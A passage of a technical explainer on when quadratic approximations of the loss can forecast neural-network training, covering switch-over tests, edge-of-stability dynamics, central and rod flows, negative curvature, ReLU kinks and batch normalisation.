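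Cohen and colleagues later measured sharpness while training networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units, using a close numerical approximation of gradient flow. The sharpness rose less in wider networks, as the theory predicts, but more in deeper networks and with more training data. In a standard convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it rose from 6.3 at initialisation to a peak of 2,227.6. A quadratic expanded at initialisation would therefore underestimate the peak sharpness by a factor of more than 350.

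In their review of the literature, Meterez and colleagues conclude that at practical widths and learning rates the tangent kernel changes too quickly for a linearisation at initialisation to be accurate. An expansion at a later checkpoint may be more accurate, but the wide-network theorems don't cover that case, so it has to be tested.

### The switch-over test

The test compares two runs that start from the same checkpoint:

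1. Save the weights and the optimiser's state, which for Adam means the momentum, the running averages of squared gradients and the position in the learning-rate schedule. Restarting Adam with empty averages would change the first steps and spoil the comparison.
2. Continue one run on the true loss and the other on the approximation. For a quadratic, the gradient of the second run on batch B is g_B + H_B(θ − θ₀), where g_B and H_B belong to the checkpoint. The Gauss-Newton version has G_B in place of H_B.
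3. Give both runs the same batches in the same order, at the same learning rates. Otherwise batch noise alone would separate them.
4. At regular intervals, evaluate the true loss at both sets of weights on the same held-out data.
5. Record how long the two losses agree to within a tolerance chosen in advance.

The choice of tolerance matters. Meterez and colleagues require

|L̂ₜ − Lₜ| / |L_ref − Lₜ| ≤ 0.1

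where L_ref is the loss at the checkpoint, Lₜ the loss of the real run and L̂ₜ the loss of the run on the approximation. The error must be at most a tenth of the improvement since the checkpoint. Suppose that the loss falls from 2.60 to 2.55 and the forecast is 2.56. The forecast is wrong by only 0.4 per cent of the loss but by 20 per cent of the improvement, so it fails. With a tolerance on the loss itself, late in training even a forecast of no change would pass. With this one, a forecast of no change always scores exactly 1.

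The predicted loss can match the actual loss even when the predicted weights are wrong, because weight errors build up mainly in flat modes, and a single flat mode has little effect on the loss. Anyone who needs the predicted weights should compare those with the actual weights too.

### A small network before and after step 800

Cohen and colleagues ran a version of this test on the small tanh network from their learning-rate experiments. At six points in the run, they switched gradient descent from the real loss to its second-order Taylor approximation around the current weights.

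| Loss | η | Switches followed by close agreement | Switches followed by fast divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2/60 | steps 200, 400, 600 | steps 800, 1,000, 1,200 |
| Squared error | 2/200 | steps 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 | steps 5,000, 6,000, 7,000 |

After the early switches, the two loss curves almost overlapped. After the late ones, the loss on the approximation soon diverged, while the real network's loss kept falling, though unevenly. The sharpness had risen past 2/η between the two groups of switches, for reasons the next section explains.

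Once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, gradient descent on the quadratic must eventually diverge, but it may do so slowly. With a sharpness one per cent above 2/η, the step factor is −1.02 and an error takes about 116 steps to grow tenfold. At five per cent above, it takes about 24. The prediction could have stayed useful for a long time if the sharpness had stayed close enough to the threshold, and Cohen and colleagues ran the experiment to check this. They leave open whether a simple change, such as ignoring one direction, would repair the approximation.

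Cai and colleagues describe the same contrast for minibatch training. When they replace the loss on each batch with its quadratic approximation, the run typically diverges quickly, while the real network stays stable. In this setting, negative eigenvalues of H can also cause the divergence.

### Agreement windows in language-model pretraining

The most extensive test so far is by Meterez and colleagues, on the 150-million-weight language model whose spectrum they measured. They saved a checkpoint after every tenth of the 3-billion-token training run. From each checkpoint, they trained for another tenth of the run on an approximation of the loss, using Adam's saved state and the original learning-rate schedule. In that schedule, the learning rate rises over the first 10 per cent of the run and then follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak. To compare the runs, they averaged each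 run's weights over about the last 4 per cent of tokens and evaluated the averages on the true loss.

They tested two approximations. The first linearises the network and keeps the cross-entropy loss. The second also replaces the loss with a quadratic of curvature G, which is the case the closed form describes. The table shows how long each stayed within the 10 per cent tolerance, as a percentage of the training run.

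| Batch size | Approximation | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linearised network | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Quadratic with G | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 64 | Linearised network | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| 64 | Quadratic with G | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 9.4 |
| 1,024 | Linearised network | 2.3 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
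| 1,024 | Quadratic with G | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 5.8 |

The paper labels these columns "Starting checkpoint", but a window can't start at 100 per cent, when training is over. The labels probably mark the end of each window, so that the column for 80 per cent covers training from 70 to 80 per cent, though the paper doesn't explain this. In the columns for 10 to 40 per cent, which are left out here, no window is longer than 1.9 per cent of training, and most are 0.3 per cent or shorter.

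Late in the run, the quadratic predicted the improvement in loss for 5 to 10 per cent of training. Each continuation lasted a tenth of the run, so an entry of 10.0 means that the prediction still held when the continuation ended.

All the entries are multiples of about 0.32, so the comparisons were apparently that far apart, and a zero means that the forecast had already failed at the first one. The first comparison comes after about nine steps at batch size 1,024 but after about 9,500 at batch size 1, so a forecast at batch size 1 could be accurate for several thousand steps and still be recorded as a zero.

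The number of steps is a poor guide to how long a forecast will last. Late in training, forecasts hold for a similar fraction of the run across batch sizes, though a tenth of the run is about 290 steps at batch size 1,024 and about 290,000 at batch size 1.

The linearised network holds the network's first derivatives constant, and the quadratic also holds the curvature of the cross-entropy loss constant. Early in training both approximations fail, so changes in the first derivatives are enough to explain the failure. In the columns for 60 and 70 per cent, the linearised network lasts between 1.5 and about 6 times as long as the quadratic, which suggests that changes in the loss's curvature matter there too. Meterez and colleagues leave the reasons to future work. They didn't test the full Hessian, so the windows don't show how long a true second-order Taylor expansion would last.

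The good agreement late in the run may depend on the learning-rate schedule. With this cosine decay, the learning rate is about 63 per cent of its peak halfway through the run, 21 per cent after four fifths and 13 per cent after nine tenths. Shorter steps keep the weights closer to the checkpoint, and the gradient that the approximation misses shrinks with the square of their distance from it. Meterez and colleagues repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate after the warm-up, again averaging the weights for evaluation. The approximations then tracked the real loss very poorly, and they suspect that instability at the constant rate is the cause. Averaging reduces noise in the evaluated weights, much as decay does, but the underlying run still takes full-length steps. A checkpoint late in training therefore doesn't guarantee that the prediction will hold for long.

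These results come from one model size, architecture and optimiser. The test is also more lenient than the closed form, which assumes a fixed preconditioner, because Adam kept updating its preconditioner during the run on the quadratic. When Meterez and colleagues froze the preconditioner for their stability experiments, nearly every combination of learning rate and batch size diverged after a single very large spike, until they removed the 1% of sequences with the largest rescaled curvature. A forecast that relies on a frozen preconditioner therefore needs its own switch-over test, with the preconditioner frozen in the second run.

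## Rising curvature and the edge of stability

The closed form keeps the Hessian fixed at the expansion point, but in a real network the sharpness usually rises during training. This rise explains why the quadratic forecasts for the small tanh network failed from step 800 onwards, after the sharpness had passed 2/η.

### Progressive sharpening

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and measured the sharpness during training. While it was below 2/η, it almost always increased, which they called progressive sharpening. They found this in fully connected and convolutional networks, under both squared error and cross-entropy, and in a Transformer trained on text. But the sharpness sometimes dipped in the first steps, most strongly when a network combined batch normalisation with squared error. Under cross-entropy, it also usually fell near the end of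 training, once the classifier had become confident.

The sharpness rises less when the network is wider or shallower, or when there is less training data. A shallow, wide network on a simple dataset can therefore be practical to train with a learning rate that stays below the stability limit for the whole run.

For standard networks, keeping the learning rate low enough to stay stable throughout training is impractical. In the convolutional network whose sharpness peaked at 2,227.6, the learning rate would have to be below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009. Training to 99 per cent accuracy at that rate would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a learning rate of 0.16.

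Many of the networks followed the same path at every learning rate until the sharpness reached 2/η. For example, 100 steps at η = 0.01 led to roughly the same weights as 50 steps at 0.02. This is the gradient flow path, so the sharpness along it determines when a run becomes unstable. If the sharpness starts at 20 and peaks at 500, any learning rate between 0.004 and 0.1 is stable at first and becomes unstable when the sharpness reaches 2/η. The Transformer and a deep network without nonlinearities did not follow the same path at every learning rate.

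The cause of progressive sharpening is still unknown. The theories below assume it occurs and explain what happens once the sharpness reaches the limit.

### What happens at 2/η

In one run at η = 0.01, the sharpness limit 2/η was 200. After the sharpness crossed it, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction with growing amplitude, as the quadratic predicts. The oscillation was at first too small to affect the loss, which spiked only after about 215 steps. But the run did not diverge, and the loss came down again. It kept falling over the long term, with many short rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

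They also showed that the learning rate limits the sharpness. They trained the small tanh network at η = 2/200 until it reached the edge, then cut the rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only when it reached the new limit of 300. With momentum, the sharpness levelled off at a higher limit, (2 + 2β)/η. Nesterov momentum has a lower limit, and the sharpness levelled off there. The next few eigenvalues of the Hessian also rose and levelled off near 2/η. In minibatch training the sharpness did not always settle at a fixed value, though larger learning rates and smaller batches kept it lower.

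A single quadratic approximation cannot reproduce any of this because its Hessian is constant, so its sharpness cannot rise or level off. It predicts that the oscillation will grow without limit if the sharpness at the expansion point is above 2/η, and die out if it is below. In a real run, the oscillation switches between growing and decaying because the curvature changes with it.

### The cubic term

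Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained the switching by keeping one more term of the Taylor expansion. Take a point θ* where the sharpness S equals 2/η, and let u be the unit eigenvector of the steepest direction. At a distance x along u, the gradient is approximately

∇L(θ* + xu) ≈ ∇L + (2/η)x u + ½x² ∇S

with ∇L and ∇S, the gradients of the loss and of the sharpness, taken at θ*. The first two terms are the quadratic approximation. The last comes from the cubic term of the loss. Differentiating the loss twice along u gives the curvature uᵀHu, and one more derivative gives the gradient of that curvature, which is ∇S. (The eigenvector also turns as the weights move, but u already maximises uᵀHu, so the turn does not affect S to first order.)

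A gradient descent step therefore includes −½ηx²∇S, which is a step downhill on the sharpness. The sign of x alternates from step to step, but x² is always positive, so these contributions add up.

Let y be the excess sharpness S − 2/η. The step factor along u is 1 − η(2/η + y), so

x → −(1 + ηy)x

Two effects change y. Ordinary descent on the loss raises the sharpness by ηa per step, where a = −∇L·∇S is positive when there is progressive sharpening. The oscillation lowers it by ½ηbx², where b = ‖∇S‖². Together,

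y → y + η(a − bx²/2)

When y is positive the oscillation grows, and once x² exceeds 2a/b the sharpness starts to fall. It goes on falling until y is negative and the oscillation has shrunk enough for progressive sharpening to take over again. The two effects balance when

x² = 2a/b and y = 0

At this point x changes sign at every step without growing or shrinking, and the sharpness stays at exactly 2/η.

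### One cycle with numbers

Gradient descent on the following function of two weights obeys these equations exactly, with y = 2z for the excess curvature along x:

L(x, z) = 10x² + x²z − z

The curvature along x is 20 + 2z. The term −z makes gradient descent increase z, which raises this curvature. At η = 0.1, the stability limit 2/η is 20, a = 2 and b = 4, so the balance is at x² = 1. The table shows a run from x = 0.5 and z = 0.

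| Step | x | Curvature along x | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 20.00 | 2.5 |
| 5 | −0.58 | 20.73 | 3.1 |
| 11 | −1.04 | 21.28 | 10.8 |
| 18 | 1.86 | 19.58 | 34.0 |
| 23 | −0.95 | 18.07 | 9.1 |
| 30 | 0.27 | 18.96 | 1.2 |
| 36 | 0.19 | 20.10 | 0.3 |

The curvature peaks at step 11, just as x² passes 1, and the loss peaks about seven steps later. If the curvature stayed at its step-11 value, the amplitude of x would reach 21 by step 36 instead of 0.19.

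Omitting the unstable direction would not fix the forecast either. Without x, the predicted weight z rises by 0.1 per step and reaches 3.6 at step 36, but in the real run it is only 0.05. This is relevant to a question Cohen and colleagues left open in 2021, whether the quadratic approximation might work if one direction were ignored. The oscillation also moves the weights along −∇S, and a forecast without the unstable direction misses this effect.

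For very small learning rates, the cycle closes and repeats. Damian and colleagues showed this by treating the two equations as a continuous system, in which the quantity

q − ln q + y²/a, with q = bx²/(2a)

stays constant. For the starting point in the table, it predicts a peak excess of 1.13, compared with 1.28 in the run. The steps in the example are too coarse for the cycle to close, so x returns to 0.19 instead of 0.5 and the next cycle is larger.

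Over many cycles, gradient descent stays close to the path that minimises the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Damian and colleagues proved this under several conditions, including that progressive sharpening is steady and that only one eigenvalue is near the limit. In other directions, training continues much as before, except that the component of the gradient that would raise the sharpness cancels out on average.

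### Central flows

Several eigenvalues often reach 2/η together. Predicting every oscillation is then impractical, because k unstable directions involve about k² interacting quantities and the motion is often chaotic. In their 2024 paper on central flows, Cohen and colleagues instead predict the path of the weights with the oscillations averaged out.

With one unstable direction, write the weights as w + xu, where w is the local average. Averaging the cubic expansion over the oscillation removes the term in x, which is as often positive as negative, but leaves the term in x². With σ² for the average of x², the averaged weights follow

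dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where one unit of time is one step of gradient descent. The sharpness stays at 2/η in real runs, so σ² must be the value that keeps it there. Setting dS/dt to zero gives

σ² = −2(∇L·∇S)/‖∇S‖²

This is the balance 2a/b from the model of Damian and colleagues, recomputed at every point along the path. Substituting it into the equation gives gradient flow with the component of ∇L along ∇S removed.

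The loss at the averaged weights never rises, because its rate of change is −η times the squared length of the remaining gradient. The actual run's loss is higher by about ½Sσ², which equals σ²/η at the edge. This is why the measured loss can jump up and down while the network keeps improving. In the two-weight example at balance, the oscillation adds 10 to the loss.

When several eigenvalues are at the limit, a covariance matrix replaces σ², and its values keep every eigenvalue at or below 2/η. When no eigenvalue is at the limit, the equation reduces to gradient flow.

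Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on a Vision Transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with squared error. At η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900, and a second Hessian eigenvalue reached 200 at about step 3,600. The predicted σ² matched the measured size of the oscillations. The real weights stayed close to the central flow but moved far from gradient flow. Barrett and Dherin's corrected flow failed at the edge of stability. The principal flow models oscillation, but it could not follow the long-term path.

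Central flows also predicted smoothed loss curves for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. The derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training, and how to extend it to minibatches is an open question. Computing a central flow also requires the gradient of the sharpness at every point, so it helps in understanding a training run but doesn't save compute by replacing one.

### Rod flow and bifurcation theory

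Two papers from 2026 try to give these ideas a firmer basis. In *Rod Flow*, Regis and Chewi (2026) rewrite gradient descent exactly in terms of the midpoint between two successive positions and half the difference between them, picturing the two positions as the ends of a rod. The difference changes sign at every step, so they follow its outer product with itself, which varies smoothly. The midpoint moves with the average of the gradients at the two ends. On a quadratic, the rod correctly shrinks when the sharpness is below 2/η and grows when it is above.

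They also work out a case in which the oscillation stabilises without a cubic term. The loss is

L(w) = ½Sw² − ¼Qw⁴

and gradient descent settles into jumping between two points with w² = (S − 2/η)/Q. For S = 21, Q = 1 and η = 0.1, these points are 1 and −1. The gradient at 1 is 20, so one step moves the weight by −2. The curvature at the minimum never changes here. The oscillation stabilises because the slope rises less than proportionally with distance, so a wider swing meets a weaker restoring force.

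On a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a Transformer, rod flow and the central flow were orders of magnitude closer to gradient descent than gradient flow was. Rod flow was more accurate than the central flow on the convolutional network and less accurate on the other two. It requires only gradients and Hessian-vector products, while the central flow solves a constrained optimisation problem at each step. Regis and Chewi started all the flows after the oscillations had settled, because no smooth equation can follow the large spikes that occur when training reaches the edge of stability. They also note that rod flow takes too much computation to replace a training run.

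Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, studies when an oscillation between two points is stable. For a single weight near a minimum, the condition is

3(L‴)² > L″L⁗

where the primes count derivatives at the minimum. The quartic loss above meets it, because its third derivative is zero and its fourth is negative. For a network, the condition also involves how the cubic term couples the steepest direction to the others.

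Networks with more weights than the data determine have whole surfaces of minima. Gan shows that the weights can oscillate across such a surface while drifting along it towards lower sharpness. Over two steps, the drift is −ηp² times the part of ∇S that lies along the surface, where p is the amplitude of the oscillation. This is the cubic effect of Damian and colleagues, summed over the two steps. Standard convergence proofs exclude the case where η is exactly 2/S at the minimum. Gradient descent started close enough to such a minimum still converges to a point on the surface if the oscillation is stable and this part of ∇S is not zero.

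The theorem assumes one steepest direction and a starting point near a minimum, so we can conclude little from it about the middle of training, where most forecasts start. There is also no explanation for why the minima of real networks should satisfy the stability condition.

### The edge in language-model pretraining

All of these theories describe full-batch training. For language models, which train on minibatches with Adam, Cai and colleagues tested for the edge by simulation in their paper of October 2026:

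1. They froze Adam's preconditioner at a checkpoint and replaced the loss on each batch by its quadratic approximation.
2. They raised every curvature by just enough to cancel the most negative one, which would otherwise make the quadratic diverge at any learning rate.
3. They trained on these quadratics with a range of learning rates around the real one, using the same batches each time.
4. They recorded the lowest rate at which the displacement from the checkpoint reached 100,000, in units scaled by the preconditioner.

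If this critical rate was within 10 per cent of the training rate, they counted the checkpoint as being at the edge of stability.

They applied the test to more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million weights. At many checkpoints, the critical learning rate was close to the one used in training. In one example, gradient descent on the quadratic approximation stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the training learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times.

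Runs with batch sizes of 512 and 1,024 spent more of their training at the edge of stability than runs with a batch size of 256. Below a threshold batch size, the simulations stayed bounded at every learning rate tested, except early in training. The threshold varied across five text datasets and was generally higher for datasets where training could use larger batches without ending at a higher loss.

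It also depended on the learning rate. After a sharp cut, the critical rate was well above the new learning rate, so the run had left the edge. The critical rate could then fall as training continued, and some runs returned to the edge. After a large enough cut, runs did not return before training ended. A peak learning rate of 0.04 was on average about ten times the critical rate. The real run did not diverge, but such high rates led to a higher final loss.

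### Varying the batch size as well

Meterez and colleagues (July 2026) tested the same three runs of their 150-million-weight model that they used to measure agreement windows. From checkpoints at 10, 50 and 100 per cent of training, they ran preconditioned minibatch steps on a quadratic whose curvature was the Gauss-Newton matrix G, for up to a tenth of the original token budget. They multiplied the learning rate and the batch size separately by ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4, and repeated each combination with ten random orderings of the data. (At batch size 1 they could only raise the batch size.) They counted a run as divergent when its loss reached 100, and any cut-off between 10 and 100,000 gave nearly the same results.

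Changing both settings reveals whether a run is close to the limit on η/B, which comes from the variation between batches, or to the limit on η itself. A run just inside one of these limits responds as follows:

| Change | Limit on η/B | Limit on η |
|---|---|---|
| Double the learning rate | diverges | diverges |
| Halve the batch size | diverges | stays stable |
| Double both | stays stable | diverges |

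At batch sizes 1 and 64, the boundary between stable and divergent runs followed a line of constant η/B. At batch size 1,024, the boundary was a maximum learning rate, as in full-batch training. Some of the original settings were unstable, but halving the learning rate always made them stable. Meterez and colleagues conclude that most of training takes place within a factor of two of the edge of stability at every batch size, and that noise sets the limit for small batches. With a constant learning rate, the run at batch size 1,024 was close to both the noise limit and the full-batch limit.

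### Why the two studies disagree about small batches

At small batch sizes, Cai and colleagues found no edge of stability, while Meterez and colleagues found one driven by noise. Meterez and colleagues attribute the difference to test length. Cai and colleagues simulated 50 steps for their smallest model and 25 for the larger ones, so their tests at small batch sizes covered very little text. Meterez and colleagues used the same number of tokens at every batch size, which took about 290,000 steps at batch size 1.

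The objection is plausible because instability from noise can build up far more slowly than instability from steep average curvature. With momentum of 0.9, a mode whose curvature is five per cent above the limit grows by a factor of 1.48 per step and reaches 100,000 times its starting size in about 30 steps, so a 50-step test would detect it. In the earlier example, one training example in a hundred has curvature 100 and the rest have none. At batch size 1 and without momentum, the mean-square limit is η = 0.02. Even at η = 0.03, the root-mean-square displacement only doubles in 50 steps and takes almost 800 to grow 100,000-fold. In 60 per cent of 50-step tests, the steep example would not appear at all.

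The theory in Cai and colleagues' paper also includes an error from stopping early, which is inversely proportional to the number of steps. But that result concerns the average over many batch sequences, while each test followed only one. Their small-batch runs were also much less noisy than the batch-size-1 example, so it is unclear how many instabilities the short tests missed.

The two quadratics also differ. Cai and colleagues kept the full Hessian and shifted its eigenvalues upwards. After warm-up, the most negative eigenvalue was at most a tenth the size of the largest positive one, so the shift would lower the critical rate in full-batch training by at most about 9 per cent, which is just under their 10 per cent tolerance. G leaves out the part of the Hessian that produced the extreme outliers, some of them positive, that Meterez and colleagues found at batch size 1,024. A test with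 the full Hessian could therefore find a lower critical rate than a test with G.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. A run that would diverge at 1.8 times its learning rate is within a factor of two of the edge, but it fails the 10 per cent criterion. Definitions cannot explain all of the disagreement, because the critical rate in Cai and colleagues' small-batch runs was above the whole range they tested.

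Meterez and colleagues responded to an earlier workshop version of Cai and colleagues' paper. The October version still uses tests of 25 or 50 steps, and it doesn't cite Meterez and colleagues or answer their objection. Running that version's shifted quadratic for equal token counts would show whether the length of the test or the choice of curvature matters more.

Meterez and colleagues also saw runs leave the edge as cosine decay lowered the learning rate, after which the curvature began to grow again. This fits their finding that the quadratic approximation predicts the loss well late in a run with decay but poorly at a constant learning rate. They infer that the oscillations have only a weak effect on the curvature by the end of training. The predictions may not stay accurate if training continues, because after a moderate cut in the learning rate the rising curvature can bring the run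 back to the edge.

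## Other ways the prediction fails: negative curvature, kinks and changing loss shape

A low enough learning rate keeps a run away from the edge of stability, at least until the sharpness rises to about 2/η. The prediction can also fail when the sharpness is well below 2/η or hasn't changed. These failures distort the prediction in different ways, so you can often identify the cause from the shape of the error.

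### Negative curvature and the edge of convexity

In the quadratic approximation, a mode with negative curvature grows at every learning rate, but a real loss curves upwards again somewhere. For example, L(θ) = −0.05θ² + 0.025θ⁴ has curvature −0.1 at the origin and minima at ±1. Suppose we expand it at the origin and start gradient descent at θ = 0.1 with η = 0.15. After 100 steps the forecast weight is 0.44 and the true weight is 0.41. After 200 steps the forecast is 1.96 and the true weight is about 0.9. After 500 steps the true weight has settled at 1, while the forecast weight is 171, with a predicted loss of about −1,500.

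Cai and colleagues observed this mismatch in language-model pretraining and named it the edge of convexity. The real runs were stable, but the quadratic approximation diverged at any learning rate. They compute the eigenvalues with Adam's rescaling and weight decay included, then divide the size of the most negative one by the largest positive one. A checkpoint is at the edge of convexity if it has a negative eigenvalue and this ratio is small, at most 0.1 in their experiments. After the learning-rate warm-up, the ratio was generally below 0.1.

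The results are a little more mixed than the paper's abstract, which describes the edge of convexity as always present. Across three model sizes at the three lowest peak learning rates, 79 of 90 checkpoints met the criterion. For the 104-million-weight model at peak rates up to 0.01, 44 of 60 did.

A negative eigenvalue can cause rapid growth even when it is only a tenth the size of the largest eigenvalue. At the edge of stability, with Adam's momentum of 0.9, the largest eigenvalue is 38/η. A negative eigenvalue of −3.8/η then makes its mode grow by a factor of 1.77 per step, or 100,000-fold in about 20 steps. With the same eigenvalues and a learning rate ten times lower, the same growth takes about 75 steps.

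Growth along negative-curvature directions depends on the product η|λ|. Learning-rate decay slows this growth by lowering η, and in one set of runs |λ| shrank too. The most negative eigenvalue was about −850 while the learning rate was constant, and between −540 and −56 once the rate had fallen below half its peak. The ratio dropped from about 0.09 to 0.03 or less.

This failure is easy to recognise because the predicted weights move ever faster in one direction without oscillating, while the predicted loss keeps falling. Cross-entropy can't be negative, so if the predicted loss falls below zero, the prediction must be wrong.

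There are three common repairs:

| Repair | Effect on a negative mode | What it discards or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Use G instead of H | curvature becomes zero or positive | all curvature of the network's own outputs, including the positive part |
| Project out the directions without positive curvature | the mode disappears | all movement along those directions, including drift along flat ones |
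| Add a quadratic penalty on the distance from the checkpoint | curvature rises to about zero or above | the true behaviour of the flat modes |

Projection leaves the remaining modes unchanged, but in the one-weight example it would keep θ at 0.1 and miss the whole descent to 1. It also requires computing the eigenvectors, which is impractical for a language model. Cai and colleagues therefore use projection to define the critical learning rate and the penalty to estimate it.

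The penalty raises every curvature by the same amount. In the running example with curvatures 10, 1, 0.01 and −0.1, a penalty of 0.1 gives 10.1, 1.1, 0.11 and 0. The steep mode barely changes, but the shallow mode, which should travel a distance of 1 to its minimum, now stops after 0.09. The penalty is therefore suitable for finding the stability limit, which depends mainly on steep modes, but not for forecasting the loss over a long period, because most of the reduction in loss comes from flat modes. At one checkpoint, Cai and colleagues found no sharp boundary between stable and unstable learning rates without a penalty. A boundary appeared with the estimated penalty of about 408 and was still visible at 600.

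Even the penalty's usefulness for stability depends on the negative eigenvalues being small relative to the sharpness. Cancelling the negative eigenvalues that Meterez and colleagues found at batch size 64 would require a penalty large enough to double the sharpness, which would roughly halve the critical learning rate.

G avoids that problem and keeps the flat directions, so it is better for forecasting the loss. But it can still be far from the true curvature, as in the Rosenbrock example. Meterez and colleagues leave the effect of the missing term to future work. In their measurements, the rescaled versions of G and H agreed best on the large eigenvalues at small batch sizes and on the small eigenvalues at batch size 1,024.

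### Kinks in ReLU networks

The slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. For the loss ½(ReLU(θ) − 1)², the gradient at θ = 0.01 is −0.99 and the curvature is 1, so the quadratic predicts a gradient of −1.01 at θ = −0.01. The true gradient there is 0. The error stays near 1 however small the step, as long as it crosses zero. The error bound based on ρ, the rate at which the Hessian changes, doesn't apply because no finite ρ exists.

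In a ReLU network, every unit has a kink for every training example. Cohen and colleagues trained one network with 400 hidden units on 5,000 images, which gives two million kinks. Each has a tiny effect on the gradient, but a step can cross many of them, and together they can act like curvature that the Hessian misses.

For example, the loss could be the average of |θ − b| over 1,000 values of b evenly spaced between −1 and 1, where each |θ − b| is a sum of two ReLUs. This average is almost exactly ½(1 + θ²), a parabola with curvature 1, but its second derivative is zero between kinks. From θ = 0.1 with η = 0.5, gradient descent roughly halves θ at every step. The quadratic approximation at θ = 0.1 has zero curvature, so it predicts that θ falls by 0.05 at every step, reaching the minimum at step 2 and then passing it. At η = 3, θ oscillates with growing swings even though the measured sharpness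 is zero.

Cohen and colleagues saw such early instabilities in some networks with ReLU or hardtanh units (hardtanh is a piecewise-linear version of tanh). The loss began to jump and the sharpness began to level off slightly before the sharpness reached 2/η. They suggest that the Taylor expansion may be poor even at tiny distances if the move switches some units on or off. In their fully connected ReLU network, gradient descent also left the gradient flow path from the start, whereas in the corresponding networks with smooth units (tanh, ELU or softplus) it followed that path until the sharpness reached 2/η.

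Kinks don't always matter this much. Three standard ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, two VGGs and a ResNet, followed the gradient flow path up to the limit. So did a convolutional tanh network whose max-pooling also introduces kinks.

Measuring the missed gradient rₖ at several distances from the checkpoint can reveal the problem. On a smooth loss, rₖ shrinks with the square of the distance. If kinks dominate, it shrinks only in proportion to the distance, or not at all. Smooth activations remove the cause. For a network that already has ReLUs, one option is to calculate Hessian-vector products from the difference between gradients at two points about as far apart as a real training step. In the example, the gradients at 0.15 and 0.05 differ by 0.1, which gives the correct curvature of 1. The result depends on the chosen distance, so it may not suit a forecast with much shorter or longer steps.

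### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit's values to have mean zero and variance one over a batch of examples, so the loss on one image depends on the other images in its batch. To obtain a fixed loss function, Cohen and colleagues divided their 5,000 images into five fixed groups of 1,000 and averaged the groups' losses. Forecasting also requires a fixed loss function, so it needs fixed groups too.

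They also found that the sharpness at the weights can be misleading for batch-normalised networks. With very small learning rates, it sometimes levelled off below 2/η, which suggests a stable run. But when they measured it at eight evenly spaced points on the line between each pair of successive weights, the maximum did rise to 2/η and stay there. They don't know why batch-normalised networks need this extra measurement. A forecast that uses only the checkpoint's Hessian could predict smooth convergence for a run that is actually oscillating.

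Another check takes less computation because it uses only gradients. Santurkar and colleagues defined *effective smoothness* in 2018 as the largest ratio of the change in the gradient to the distance moved, for moves along the update up to a chosen length. Cohen and colleagues tracked it in a convolutional ReLU network, with and without batch normalisation. In both cases it was close to zero at first and jumped to 2/η when training reached the edge of stability. A steady oscillation should give this value. Each step has length η‖g‖ and changes the gradient from g to −g, so the ratio is 2‖g‖/(η‖g‖) = 2/η.

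The distance over which smoothness is measured matters, because curvature beyond the end of a step doesn't affect that step. Santurkar and colleagues reported that batch normalisation makes the loss of a deep linear network much smoother, but they measured over 30 times the training step. When Cohen and colleagues repeated the measurement over the actual step, the measured value stayed at 2/η both with and without batch normalisation.

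Initialisation is a particularly bad point to expand around for some networks that combine batch normalisation with squared error. Their sharpness dropped early in training and never returned to its initial value, but a quadratic expanded at step 0 keeps that initial sharpness throughout.

### Falling curvature under cross-entropy

In a two-class problem, let z be the score for the correct class and p the probability that the network assigns to that class. The cross-entropy loss is −log p, its slope with respect to z is −(1 − p), and its curvature is p(1 − p).

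| p | Score z | Loss | Size of slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.105 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0010 |

An example that the network classifies with 99.9 per cent confidence has 250 times less curvature than one on which it is undecided. Late in training, most examples are already on the correct side, and gradient descent can reduce their loss further just by scaling up the last layer, which increases the margin by which each correct score leads.

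Scaling up the last layer also makes the scores more sensitive to the earlier weights, which counteracts the fall in p(1 − p). Suppose p is 0.9 and the last layer doubles. The score rises to 4.39 and p(1 − p) falls from 0.09 to 0.012. The derivatives of the score with respect to the earlier weights double, so their squares quadruple. The example's contribution to G in those layers therefore falls to about 54 per cent of its original value. A second doubling reduces it to about 5 per cent of that.

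Cohen and colleagues measured both effects in a network trained to tell aeroplanes from cars. The largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ, which leaves out the curvature of the loss function, kept rising until the end of training. The margins also grew, so p(1 − p) fell, and the sharpness fell with it. They found the same pattern with ten classes. But in a run with a batch size of 8, the sharpness started to fall when the training accuracy was only 66 per cent, too early for large margins to explain it.

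This effect makes the predicted loss level off while the real loss keeps falling, as in the earlier two-class example, where the quadratic has a minimum and the loss does not. The usual fix is to linearise only the network and keep the cross-entropy loss. This approximation generally stayed accurate for longer in the switch-over tests, but it has no closed-form trajectory, so predicting with it means simulating gradient descent step by step.

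### Losses that grow more slowly than a quadratic

A loss can be steep close to a minimum and much flatter further out. Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) analysed this multiscale structure in *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*. According to Gan, they found that subquadratic growth (slower than a parabola's) prevents divergence.

The following loss has two scales:

L(θ) = ½θ² + 0.0039 √(1 + (100θ)²)

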